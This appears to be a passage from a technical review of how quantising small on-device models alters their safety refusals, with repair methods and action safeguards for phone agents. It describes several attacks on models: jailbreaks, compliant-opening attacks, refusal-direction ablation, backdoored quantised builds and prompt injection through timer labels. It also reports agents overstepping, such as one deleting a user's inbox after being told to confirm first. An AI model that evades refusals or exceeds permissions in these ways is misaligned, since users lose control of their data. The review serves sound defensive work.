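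In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) criticise earlier studies for relying on such aggregate scores and for comparing only one quantised version with the original. A single comparison cannot show whether a decline was gradual or sudden. Developers can avoid relying on aggregate scores by counting the answers that changed in each direction for each group. This test is needed even when the refusal score is good. Kaya cites a study of sixteen models by Wu and colleagues in which quantisation affected some kinds of decision more than others.

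### Why the audits disagree

The audits differ in so many ways that no single cause can explain their results. The table compares the four main ones.

| Audit | Models | 4-bit formats | Scorer | Result at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadadekar | 6, from 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters | Q4_K_M, AWQ, GPTQ | Keywords and a judge | Q4_K_M steady by the judge; large losses in most AWQ and GPTQ builds |
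| Prasad and Pal | 9, from six families | AWQ | Six judges | Same or safer in seven models |
| Li and colleagues | 6, from 1 to 8 billion | NF4 | Keywords | Refusals both lost and gained |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | 2, with 1.7 and 4 billion | AWQ, simple rounding | A judge | Little change with AWQ; more compliance with simple rounding |

Software is the most likely explanation for the largest losses. Two of the audits tested Llama-3.2-1B. Kadadekar's keyword-based refusal scores for it fell by 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ. Li and colleagues also used keywords and 4 bits, but they ran the original and quantised models in the same library, and the quantised model refused more often. They used NF4, a different format from AWQ and GPTQ, so this comparison is not conclusive. Running the 16-bit Llama in Transformers with Kadadekar's prompts would show how much of the loss came from the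 software.

Software can weaken refusal without changing the weights, for example by omitting a marker or system prompt from the chat template. The text around a request can also affect refusal. Li and colleagues used each model's official template, while Agnihotri and colleagues put five worked examples before each request because this made the replies more coherent. An agent on a phone receives a different prompt from either of these, because its prompt also contains a tool list and earlier results.

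Quantisation mostly reverses a model's decision on requests that it only narrowly refused or answered. An audit made up of blatantly harmful requests could therefore miss a drop in refusals of ambiguous ones.

Another possible cause is calibration data, the sample text that AWQ and GPTQ use. According to Banterhearts, this text normally contains no harmful requests, so nothing in it leads the methods to protect the weights involved in refusal. Kadadekar identified neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, and found that they had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others. But the ratio was no higher in the builds that lost refusals than in the rest, so it does not explain which builds fail. Simple rounding, which uses no calibration data, did worse than AWQ in tests by Agnihotri and colleagues.

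Because of these differences, a developer can tell little about a build's safety from the name of its format. Q4_K_M did better than the other 4-bit formats in Kadadekar's audit, but Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds because its truthfulness score had changed by 11 points. Kadadekar rejected none of the GGUF builds at 5 bits or more, but advises testing those too. All these results come from six models and one set of prompts.

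### From refusing in chat to refusing a tool call

All these audits scored written replies in chat. An agent does harm through tool calls, so its refusal rate in chat is only a proxy for what it will do. Harmful requests to an agent may also look more ordinary than those in chat. Whether "Send this to everyone in my contacts" is harmful depends on the message, which the model may have read several steps earlier.

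The harness can also prevent the model from refusing. Safety tuning teaches a model to refuse by beginning its reply with words such as "I can't", but a harness that uses constrained decoding to force a tool call blocks those words. The model then has to choose one of the available tools, even if it would have refused the request in chat. It can still refuse if the harness provides a tool for declining requests or allows plain-text answers.

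Testing refusal in an agent requires harmful requests that suit its tools. For example, the calendar agent could be asked to send Ana forty threatening messages overnight. The test should use simulated tools and score the log of calls. If the agent apologises and then calls `send_message` with a threat, it has failed, although a keyword scorer would record a refusal. If it agrees but makes no call, the developer can't yet count that as a refusal, because the agent may have been unable to do the task. As in the injection tests, a matching harmless request, such as sending Ana several reminders, checks for this.

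## Comparing a build with its original and repairing it

The audits can't show whether a particular build still refuses what its original refuses, so the developer has to compare the two directly. Kaya's study of November 2026 is a good example to follow. It covers Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B, three chat models of about the size that phones run. Kaya wrote down the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them.

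### A paired test on 400 prompts

Kaya gave each original and its builds the same prompts, with greedy decoding, and a judge model labelled whether each reply did what the prompt asked. One test used 400 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get it past a model's safety training. For Llama-3.2-3B, the results were:

| | 4-bit build complied | 4-bit build did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
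| Original complied | 126 | 54 | 180 |
| Original did not | 13 | 207 | 220 |
| Total | 139 | 261 | 400 |

The original complied with 45.0% of the prompts and the build with 34.8%, a fall of 10.3 points. To check whether chance could explain the fall, Kaya used McNemar's test, which ignores the 333 prompts on which the two versions agreed. The other 67 split 54 to 13. If rounding had no overall effect, each of these prompts would be equally likely to fall on either side, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least this uneven is

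p = 2 × Σ C(67, i) / 2^67, summed over i from 0 to 13, ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁷

or about one in two million.

Using the same prompts for both versions makes the test more sensitive, because an unusually hard or easy prompt affects both. With 400 shared prompts, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 3.9 points, compared with about 6.7 if each version gets a different set of 400.

A small test can easily miss a change, so finding no significant change is not enough to approve a build. Kaya counts two versions as equivalent only if the 90% interval of the shift lies entirely within 5 points of zero. With 400 prompts and 67 disagreements, the interval extends about 3.4 points in each direction, so a build passes if its measured shift is at most about 1.6 points. With 100 prompts and the same disagreement rate, the interval extends 6.7 points in each direction, so no build could pass, even with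 a measured shift of zero.

### Why a single changed label means little

Kaya also ran an 8-bit build of each model as a control. Rounding to 8 bits hardly changes the probabilities a model assigns to ordinary text, so this build shows how much the labels vary when the model is almost undamaged. The table gives results for a test with 562 harmful requests, in which the software supplied the opening of each reply.

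| Model | Labels changed, 8-bit | Shift in harmful replies, 8-bit | Labels changed, 4-bit | Shift in harmful replies, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 9.6% | +0.7 points | 18.0% | +6.2 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1% | −1.2 points | 18.5% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.0% | −1.2 points | 8.0% | −1.6 points |

Only the 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B shifted significantly. The 4-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B received a different label on 104 prompts, but 52 changed in each direction.

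In the order of the table, only 8%, 35% and 7% of the 8-bit replies matched the original's token for token, because one changed token can alter everything after it. A reply close to the boundary between refusing and complying can then do either.

Sampling also changes labels. Two sampled runs of the same 16-bit original disagreed on 15.1% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B and 18.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. A list of requests that the original refused and the build answered is therefore weak evidence that quantisation did harm. The developer also has to count the requests that the original answered and the build refused, and compare the difference between the two counts with that of the 8-bit control.

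### Two shifts in opposite directions

In the test with 562 requests, every version of a model continued from the same compliant openings, which were eight tokens long and came from a copy of the original that no longer refused. The original Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 18.0% of cases and its 4-bit build in 24.2%. The build alone produced harmful content on 68 requests, compared with 33 for the original alone.

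Because the judge undercounts harm in replies that stop at the length limit, Kaya also measured the shift with the hand labels mentioned earlier. For Qwen2.5-3B, these covered all 101 pairs that the judge had split, 25 of the 68 it had labelled harmful in both versions, and 25 of the 393 it had labelled harmful in neither. Kaya saw each pair in random order, without knowing which version had written which reply. On these labels the shift was +19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The interval is wide partly because each hand-labelled pair from the group of 393 represents about 16 pairs. The hand labels confirm the direction of the shift but leave its size uncertain, and they come from one person.

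| Change from original to 4-bit build | Compliant opening supplied | Jailbreak prompts, no opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 points | +3.8 points |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 are significant after correction for the number of tests. When Kaya started the replies to the jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", Llama's shift almost vanished, so the shift seems to depend on the model writing its own opening. Supplying an opening is not a realistic attack on a model stored on a device, because the device's owner can remove the safety training directly. But a harness that forces a tool call also prevents the model from writing its own opening. Kaya tested only prose openings, so a developer would have to measure the effect of a forced call.

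Llama's fall does not mean that quantisation made it safer, because its refusal rate on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks also rose, from 9.5% to 15.2%. It refused plain safe requests about as often as before. Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks fell from 21.0% to 12.4%. A test with only harmful prompts would have shown Llama's change as an improvement and missed the drop in Qwen3-4B's refusals of harmless requests.

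Kaya first noticed the shifts on 200 other jailbreak prompts, where they were larger, at −14.5 points for Llama-3.2-3B and +10.0 for Qwen3-4B. The Qwen3-4B shift shrank to +3.8 points on the new prompts, so a developer who finds a change while looking through many results should confirm it on prompts that weren't used to find it.

### The size of the error or its pattern

Refusal might be so fragile that any change to the weights as large as the rounding error would have the same effect, or the effect might depend on which weights move and in which direction. To test this, Kaya calculated the rounding error of every weight, E, altered it according to different rules, and added each result to the original weights, W. The second column below shows each rule applied to the four weights from the rounding example at the start. The other columns show the change in harmful or compliant replies,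 in percentage points, on the test where each model had shifted.

| Version | Example weights | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, W | 0.12, −0.30, 0.07, 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 4-bit build, W + E | 0.10, −0.30, 0.05, 0.45 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the error, W + ½E | 0.11, −0.30, 0.06, 0.45 | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error, W + 2E | 0.08, −0.30, 0.03, 0.45 | +10.7 | −17.8 |
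| Mirrored error, W − E | 0.14, −0.30, 0.09, 0.45 | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Same errors, shuffled among the weights | 0.12, −0.32, 0.07, 0.43 | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random errors of the same overall size | 0.14, −0.31, 0.08, 0.436 | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The real build's shifts depended on more than the size of its error. The six shuffled and random versions did not reproduce them, averaging +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama. The mirrored errors moved both models in the opposite direction, and a larger dose of the real error produced a larger shift. A 16-bit model with the unaltered error reproduced both shifts, so the software that runs 4-bit weights did not cause them.

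The evidence is stronger for Qwen than for Llama. Llama's three shuffled versions shifted, on average, nearly half as much as the real build, so part of its change may not depend on the exact pattern of errors. Neither mirrored version differed significantly from its original, though both differed clearly from the real build. Six random draws give only a rough idea of what other errors of this size would do.

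Still, the result helps explain why audits disagree. Each build has its own rounding error, so two builds of the same model can shift in different directions. The result also shows the limits of quality checks. With half the real rounding error, Llama's compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points, while the probability it gave to ordinary replies had changed by only 0.005 nats per token. Kaya thinks a perplexity check would probably miss this shift.

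### Refusal directions and safety neurons

Research on models' internals explains why weight changes can affect refusal, but it does not yet predict which builds will be affected. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called its internal state. According to earlier work that Kaya cites, a single direction in the space of possible states largely controls refusal. Removing that direction from the state stops a model from refusing. Kaya used this method to make the copies that supplied the compliant openings.

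Kaya measured how far each build's state pointed along the refusal direction just before the build wrote its part of the reply. The value fell in 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, as expected for a build that refuses less, and rose with the mirrored error. But it fell nearly as far in one of the random versions and in another 4-bit format, neither of which became more compliant. It fell even further on the jailbreak prompts, where the 4-bit build's behaviour had not changed significantly. For Llama-3.2-3B, the version with twice the error changed most in behaviour, but its state moved in the wrong direction. A developer who relied on this measurement would reject some harmless builds and could approve a changed one.

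Other work has looked for individual neurons that matter for refusal. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) found 48 to 130 such neurons, about 0.01% of the total, in each of ten models that accept images and text. Disabling them reduced refusals of written requests by 9% to 33%. In some models, however, this mostly removed the usual refusal phrases, and a judge found that the model still declined. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) disabled such neurons in Qwen3-8B, and the average success rate of attacks across languages rose by about 26%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

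Rounding, however, changes all the weights slightly instead of switching off a few neurons. Kadadekar tried four standard measurements of internal activity, and none distinguished the builds that had lost refusals from the others. For now, the only reliable way to detect a change in refusal is to read or score the replies.

### Rounding the KV cache

Quantising the KV cache can change a model's refusals even if the weights are left alone. Xu and colleagues tested this in eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, all with 16-bit weights. In the Mistral-7B result mentioned earlier, the model with a 4-bit cache complied with 15.2% of the requests the original had refused, although its perplexity barely changed.

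This measure counts lost refusals but not new ones. As Kaya's control shows, some refusals can disappear by chance while others appear, so a small loss may be due to chance. But in a simulation with an evenly spaced 8-bit cache, Qwen2.5-7B lost only 0.2% of its refusals. If chance changes are similarly rare in Mistral, they can't account for its 15.2% loss.

The precision at which refusals collapse varies widely:

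- Qwen2.5-7B begins to fail at 6 bits and loses 90.3% of its refusals at 4. Its perplexity also explodes at 6 bits, so an ordinary quality check would catch the problem.
- Llama-3.1-8B loses only 1.7% at 3 bits, even though its perplexity has risen sharply, and 58.1% at 2 bits.
- Gemma-2-9B loses 0.8% at 3 bits and 91.8% at 2.

The number of bits does not fully describe a cache format. In vLLM, a program for running models on servers, Qwen2.5-7B lost 30.3% of its refusals with one 8-bit floating-point format and 7.1% with another. The worse format uses more of its 8 bits to cover a wide range of values and fewer to distinguish close values.

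Xu and colleagues attribute the collapses to the range of the numbers in the cache. Suppose all the numbers in a layer share sixteen evenly spaced levels, and one channel (one position in the stored vectors) ranges from −40 to 40. The levels are then 5.3 apart. If another channel carries information about refusal and ranges only from −1 to 1, nearly all of its detail disappears. If that channel had its own scale, its levels would be 0.13 apart. Separate scales don't help, though, if the channels that matter for refusal have the widest range.

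Their diagnostic compares the two arrangements at the most sensitive layer, on about 20 prompts:

reduction = 1 − (share of refusals lost with separate scales / share lost with one shared scale)

If separate scales lowered the loss from 40% to 8%, the reduction would be 0.8. Xu and colleagues recommend a separate scale for each group of 64 channels when the reduction is above 0.7, and keeping the cache of the most sensitive layers at 16 bits when it is below 0.3. For values in between, or when many layers are sensitive, they combine the two. The procedure takes about 35 minutes on a data-centre GPU, recovers up to 97% of the lost refusals and adds at most 7% to the memory in most cases. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, attribute the differences between models to how developers trained them after pretraining, not to their architecture.

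None of this covers a build with both 4-bit weights and a quantised cache, the combination a phone is most likely to use. A developer also can't rely on the model family to predict the effect of a quantised cache. In *Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6 with q8_0 and q4_0 KV cache*, localbench measured how much llama.cpp's 8- and 4-bit caches changed the models' output probabilities. Gemma 4 was sensitive and Qwen 3.6 was not, roughly the reverse of what Xu and colleagues had found for refusal in older models from the same families. The paired test should therefore use the cache setting that will ship and prompts as long as those the agent will handle.

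### Repairing a build

If a build fails the comparison, the developer can retrain some of its weights, keep some at higher precision, change how the software chooses the rounded values, or switch to another format.

*Q-resafe* describes a method that retrains the build to prefer the original's reply over its own for each training prompt. It updates only the weights that most influence safety (60% of all weights by default) and stores the changes at the build's precision. In a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat, the success rate of harmful requests fell from 42.2% to 1.8%, compared with 0.3% for the 16-bit original. Updating 20% of the weights lowered it only to 13.9%.

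The build in that test seems to have come from QLoRA, which fine-tunes a quantised model, so fine-tuning may have caused much of the damage. AWQ, which involves no fine-tuning, did less damage, raising attack success from 29.8% to 37.1% at temperature 0.95. A variant of the repair method that keeps the important weights at 16 bits brought it back to 30.6%. Selecting weights mainly saves time, since ordinary preference training of a whole QLoRA build reached the same 2.4% as the selective method but took 3.8 hours instead of 1.2. The tests cover only Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B.

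*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* describes a method that doesn't require retraining. The method scores each weight by its influence on safety and bias, subtracts its influence on general text, and leaves the highest-scoring 60% of weights unrounded. The table shows the share of safe replies to harmful requests in three languages for Llama-3.1-8B.

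| Language | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Korean | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Arabic | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |

Keeping weights at their original values can restore the original's behaviour, but it doesn't explain why the build is 51 points safer than the original in Korean. That gain must come from the rounding of the other 40% of weights, or from a difference in how the versions ran. Either way, the build behaves differently from its original and also needs testing on harmless requests.

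The method also loses most of the memory savings from quantisation. With 60% of weights at 16 bits and 40% at 4, the average is 11.2 bits, so a 3-billion-parameter model takes 4.2 GB, more than the 3.2 GB of an 8-bit build. Keeping only 20% of the weights at 16 bits lowers the average to 6.4 bits. At that setting, Llama-3.1-8B still complied with slightly fewer harmful requests than the AWQ build, but its accuracy on multiple-choice safety questions fell from 76.5% to about 74%. The tests covered only AWQ and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and did not include attackers who adapt to the defence.

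Many developers fine-tune a small model on tool calls before quantising it, and fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the training data is harmless. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) repair this damage during quantisation. They first train a simple classifier at each layer of the aligned model to separate its internal states for harmful and harmless requests. When quantising the fine-tuned model, they choose scales and clipping limits that preserve the states for harmless requests and push the states for harmful requests further to the harmful side, where the model tends to refuse.

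Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on data in which 10% of the examples were harmful, and it then gave harmful replies to 44.2% of harmful requests. Q-realign lowered this to 8.7% with weights and activations at 8 bits, and to 13.6% with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. With both at 4 bits the rate was 2.9%, but only because the model had become incoherent. The repair takes about 40 minutes on a desktop graphics card. Tan and colleagues did not test whether it restores refusals lost through quantisation, and their models have 7 to 9 billion parameters. A developer who fine-tunes should also compare the build with the chat model from before fine-tuning, because a comparison with the fine-tuned original would not reveal damage from fine-tuning.

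*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also changes how the software quantises. The method adjusts the weights before rounding so that the build's output stays close to that of the chat model and away from that of the base model, which has had no safety tuning. It needs no harmful examples but does need the base model, which some makers do not release. With weights and activations quantised to 4 bits this way, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1% on multiple-choice safety questions, compared with 57.5% for the best existing method and 62.6% for the original. For Qwen2-7B, the method beat the best existing one by only 0.3 points. These scores do not show whether the method preserves refusals, because choosing a safe answer is different from refusing a request.

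The cheapest repair is to try another format. Kaya's results for the two models that shifted are below, in percentage points.

| Format | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.5 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Default 4-bit | 4.5 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.5 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.5 | Build failed | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.0 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| MXFP4 (4-bit floating point) | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |

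Neither model shifted significantly at 8 bits or with Q4_K_M. Q4_K_M's extra half bit per weight does not explain its result, because a build of Qwen2.5-3B with smaller groups also used 5.0 bits per weight and still shifted by 4.1 points. Kaya recommends 8 bits where memory allows. However, these results cover two models with greedy decoding, and nothing Kaya measured predicts which format will suit another model.

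A new format can also introduce new faults. The MXFP4 build of Qwen2.5-3B did not shift when given a compliant opening, but in 10.5% of its replies to harmless prompts it continued past the end of its answer and made up a message from the user. In an agent, the model could then act on that message. No other build that Kaya checked for this fault had it.

| Repair | Cost to the developer | Main gap in the evidence |
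|---|---|---|
| *Q-resafe* | About an hour of GPU training | Two older 7-billion-parameter models |
| Protecting critical weights | 6 to 11 bits per weight | Only AWQ; gains over the original unexplained |
| Q-realign | About 40 minutes on one graphics card | Repairs fine-tuning damage, not tested on losses from quantisation |
| Wee and colleagues' method | About 26 minutes on a data-centre GPU for a 7-billion-parameter model | Multiple-choice questions, not refusals |
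| Another format | One conversion and a new test | Two 3-billion-parameter models |

None of these tests measured refusals by an agent with tools. For a phone, it makes sense to try Q4_K_M or 8 bits before any method that needs training, because standard software already runs both. A developer who picks the best of several formats should test it again on new prompts, since its score may be partly due to luck. The tool-call tests also need repeating after any repair, because a repaired build has different weights.

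### Knowing where a build comes from

Someone can prepare a model that behaves well at 16 bits and misbehaves only once quantised. The developer therefore has to test the exact file that will ship, even if the original did well. A few hundred prompts may still miss misbehaviour that appears only on certain topics, so the developer also needs to know who made the file.

As Kaya notes, third parties make many of the 4-bit copies in use, often with a single command. A developer who quantises the maker's own release has one fewer party to trust, but still depends on the maker.

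Carelessness can also make a build unsafe. Some quantisation methods fine-tune the model on sample text as they round its weights. *Q-resafe* tested one such method, AQLM, on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Harmful requests succeeded 18.5% of the time when the sample text was harmless and 77.4% when it consisted of ten harmful examples. The developer should therefore find out which method produced a build and what data it used.

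Kaya's paper identifies each original by a hash of its weight files, a short code that changes if any part of the files changes, and gives the versions of the quantisation software. A developer can keep the same record for a product:

- the hashes of the original and of the shipped file, and where each came from;
- the quantisation tool, its version and settings, and any sample text it used;
- the runtime version, the chat template and the precision of the KV cache.

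If any of these changes, the earlier comparison no longer applies and the developer should repeat it. When the operating system supplies the model, the developer may have no file to hash and no 16-bit original to run. The developer can still record the system and model versions, keep the replies from the last approved version, and compare them with the new replies to the same prompts after each update.

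## Choosing which actions the agent may take

Even a well-tested build will make some wrong calls, so the developer also has to decide how much harm a wrong call can do. An agent that can only search the calendar may give a wrong answer, but it can't cancel a meeting.

### Four classes of action

| Class | Examples | Usual cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Finding an event, searching notes | A wrong answer, or private data in the model's input |
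| Reversible change | Creating a private event, setting an alarm, moving a file to the bin | The time it takes to notice and undo it |
| Communication | Sending a message, inviting someone, posting a photo | Someone else has read it and may have acted on it |
| Irreversible or costly | Paying, deleting permanently, unlocking a door | Lost money, lost data or physical harm |

One tool can belong to several classes. If `move_event` moves a private reminder, the user can move it back. But if it moves a meeting with ten attendees, the calendar may notify all ten, and moving the meeting back sends ten more notices, so that call belongs in the communication class. The harness should classify each call once it has the arguments, and apply the strictest class that fits.

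The effects of other actions depend on time or repetition. Switching off a freezer's smart plug can be reversed only until the food thaws. *From Interaction to Impact* (2024), a taxonomy of phone actions, separates actions that have no further effect when repeated from those that switch a setting back. Setting a light to "off" a second time changes nothing, but pressing its power button a second time turns it back on.

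Even letting the agent set timers can create a security risk. Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a talk for developers, points out that a timer may have a text label, which the model writes. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the model store instructions in that label, and they would enter the model's input the next time it listed the timers.

Developers should sort tools into classes by hand where they can. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a large language model sort tools by their descriptions. In a simulation where the user had forbidden one category of action, this method let through 14% of the tools in that category.

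### A home-automation system tested job by job

Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, studied Wactorz, an open-source home-automation system already in use. It calls a language model for five jobs: sorting requests by type, choosing a management action such as listing automations, controlling devices, planning automations and writing their code. They tested nine models on 280 cases based on a real household and a real office. The table shows the share of cases that seven of the models got right.

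| Model | Sorting requests | Management action | Controlling devices | Planning | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 61.1% | 78.6% | 62.1% | 30.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 91.7% | 92.9% | 50.9% | 52.0% | 38.0% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 83.3% | 89.3% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 34.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 91.7% | 96.4% | 81.9% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 86.1% | 89.3% | 95.7% | 76.0% | 84.0% |
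| Gemma 4 26B | 91.7% | 96.4% | 94.8% | 88.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (hosted) | 94.4% | 92.9% | 99.1% | 84.0% | 100% |

The better small models did about as well as the hosted one at the first two jobs, which only require choosing a label. They were much worse at planning.

Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen3.5 4B had similar total scores for controlling devices, 56.0% and 50.9%, but they made opposite mistakes. In 39 of the 116 cases, the building did not have the requested device, so the right response was to do nothing. Gemma acted on 87.2% of these requests. Qwen acted on none of them, but it also did nothing in 72.7% of the cases where it should have acted. A developer could not tell from the total scores which model acted when it shouldn't and which failed to act when it should.

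The prompt included an instruction never to substitute another device, with the example of a request to turn off a TV in a building without one. Constrained decoding would not have solved the problem either, because 53 of the 70 commands that models issued for missing devices named a real device in the building.

E2B and E4B are the models behind Gemini Nano 4. On a subset of 32 requests for missing devices, E2B acted when it should not have in 27 cases and E4B in 6. Size does not fully explain the difference, since Qwen3.5 4B did worse than the 2B model at controlling devices. All the local models were 4-bit builds, and Kasnesis and colleagues did not run the unquantised originals, so the effect of quantisation is unknown. The harness may also have contributed to the failures, because it put the building's whole device list into the prompt, at an average of about 28,000 tokens for the hosted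 model.

Kasnesis and colleagues then ran the live system in three configurations and had a person judge the results. Excluding three cases that hit faults in the surrounding software, the system succeeded in 39 of 43 cases with every job hosted, 39 with only planning and code generation hosted, and 35 with everything local. Hosting only those two jobs cost 28% as much as hosting all five. They expect their method of testing each job separately to carry over to other systems, but not this division of jobs between hosted and local models.

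The division would be hard to copy on a phone. The local model that controlled the devices in the live test was apparently the 26-billion-parameter Gemma, which is too large to run on one. The best small model, E4B, got nearly one in five device requests wrong.

### What each safeguard costs and how it fails

| Safeguard | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No access | The user has to do the task | Another tool has the same effect |
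| Confirmation | An interruption for every action | The user approves without reading |
| Preview | More reading, and more work for the developer | It omits the effect that matters |
| Undo | The harness must save the earlier state | The user notices too late |
| Delay | The action happens later | The user isn't looking, or the app closes first |
| Spending cap | It blocks some purchases the user wants | Several small payments add up |
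| Larger model | Money, time and a connection | The phone is offline, private data leaves it, or the larger model is wrong too |

Removing a tool is the most reliable safeguard because it doesn't depend on the model or the user. The developer still has to look for other ways the agent could cause the same effect, since an agent without a delete tool may be able to overwrite a file. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another way after a user denies permission. The harness should therefore end that part of the task when the user denies permission.

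Requiring confirmation works only if the harness enforces it. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

Users also approve actions they never asked for. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who had to approve every action blocked only 59.6% of those that went beyond the tasks. In this group, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, 35% let the agent read their bank transactions and 32% let it buy a $25 lounge pass. Not every approval was necessarily a mistake, since some participants may have wanted these things and no real money was at stake.

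Asking users less often reduced protection only slightly. In a second group, a large model allowed eight harmless actions and asked the user about ten others, including all seven unrequested ones. Users in this group blocked 53.9% of the unrequested actions. Letting users write the rules is not a substitute for safe defaults. A third group set its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and blocked only about 40%. These users chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

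People may also stop reading prompts that appear often. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 3 of 16 users of AI agents said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had switched off approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

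A preview addresses the second problem by showing the user the action's effect. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps. In one scenario, the user wants to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices, but the agent has copied the full invoice data into the attachment. The recipient and file name look fine, so an ordinary approval prompt doesn't reveal the mistake. Eighty volunteers made twelve decisions each, half of them on requests that broke the user's rules.

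| What the prompt showed | Approved forbidden actions | Approved legitimate actions | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing more information. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance. Even the best preview let through almost a quarter of the forbidden actions. On a real phone, forbidden actions would be much rarer, so users would probably pay less attention.

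Detailed previews are also impractical to use for every action. If 10 of every 1,000 actions were forbidden and people behaved as they did in this study, replacing the short description with the best preview would stop about three more forbidden actions. It would also make users reject about 58 more legitimate ones and spend nearly five more hours deciding. That may be worthwhile for payments, but not for alarms.

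For reversible changes, offering undo is usually better than asking for confirmation, because the user doesn't have to do anything when the agent is right. The harness has to save the old state before the change and tell the user what changed. Undo fails once someone else has acted on the change, so it suits a private event better than a shared one.

Delaying messages gives some of the same protection. The harness holds the message for, say, 20 seconds and shows a cancel button. If the phone closes the app during that time, the message may never go out, so the agent should report it as "waiting" until it has been sent.

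A spending cap limits the loss even if the model, the user and the preview all fail. It has to cover total spending over a period, because with only a €20 cap per payment, an agent with eight turns could spend €160 on one task. The total should also include payments whose outcome is unknown.

### Handing the task to a larger model

A hand-off can fail without anyone noticing. In the home-automation test, one agent could not reach its language model and produced a statistical summary instead, with no warning. On a phone, the harness should notify the user that the task needs a connection instead of running it on the small model.

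A hand-off also sends data to the hosted model. In that system, the model received the full list of devices in the building with each device request. A phone agent might similarly send the user's contacts or calendar. The harness should treat a hand-off as communication, send only what the task needs and let the user refuse.

The larger model needs the same limits as the small one. When a user asked the home system to turn on the living-room lights whenever the door opened, the fully hosted version turned on every light in the house. The versions with local models correctly replied that there was no door sensor.

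The harness also needs a rule for when to hand over. It could use the small model's confidence, but the evidence for this is weak. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) gave 8,398 multiple-choice questions to an 8-bit Qwen3-0.6B, which got about half of them right. They measured its uncertainty by how evenly it spread its probability over the answers. This uncertainty predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.68, where guessing gives 0.5. Asking again with the options in a different order raised the AUROC to 0.73 but required a second pass. Comparing the answer with that of a lower-precision copy did not help.

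Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found token probabilities even less informative in unquantised models with 0.36 to 1.24 billion parameters. These models gave nearly every token a probability close to 1, whether the answer was right or wrong. Mudgal averaged over all the tokens in a reply, while Khan and T looked only at the choice between answers, which may explain part of the difference.

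Mudgal had more success sampling five answers from the small model and passing the question to a larger one when they disagreed. Accuracy rose by an average of 26 points over five tests when SmolLM2-360M was the small model and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3.5-mini was the larger one. But the method failed with Gemma3-1B, which gave the same wrong answer each time and so never triggered a hand-off. Each test had only 20 to 50 questions, and sampling five answers takes far more time and battery than sampling one.

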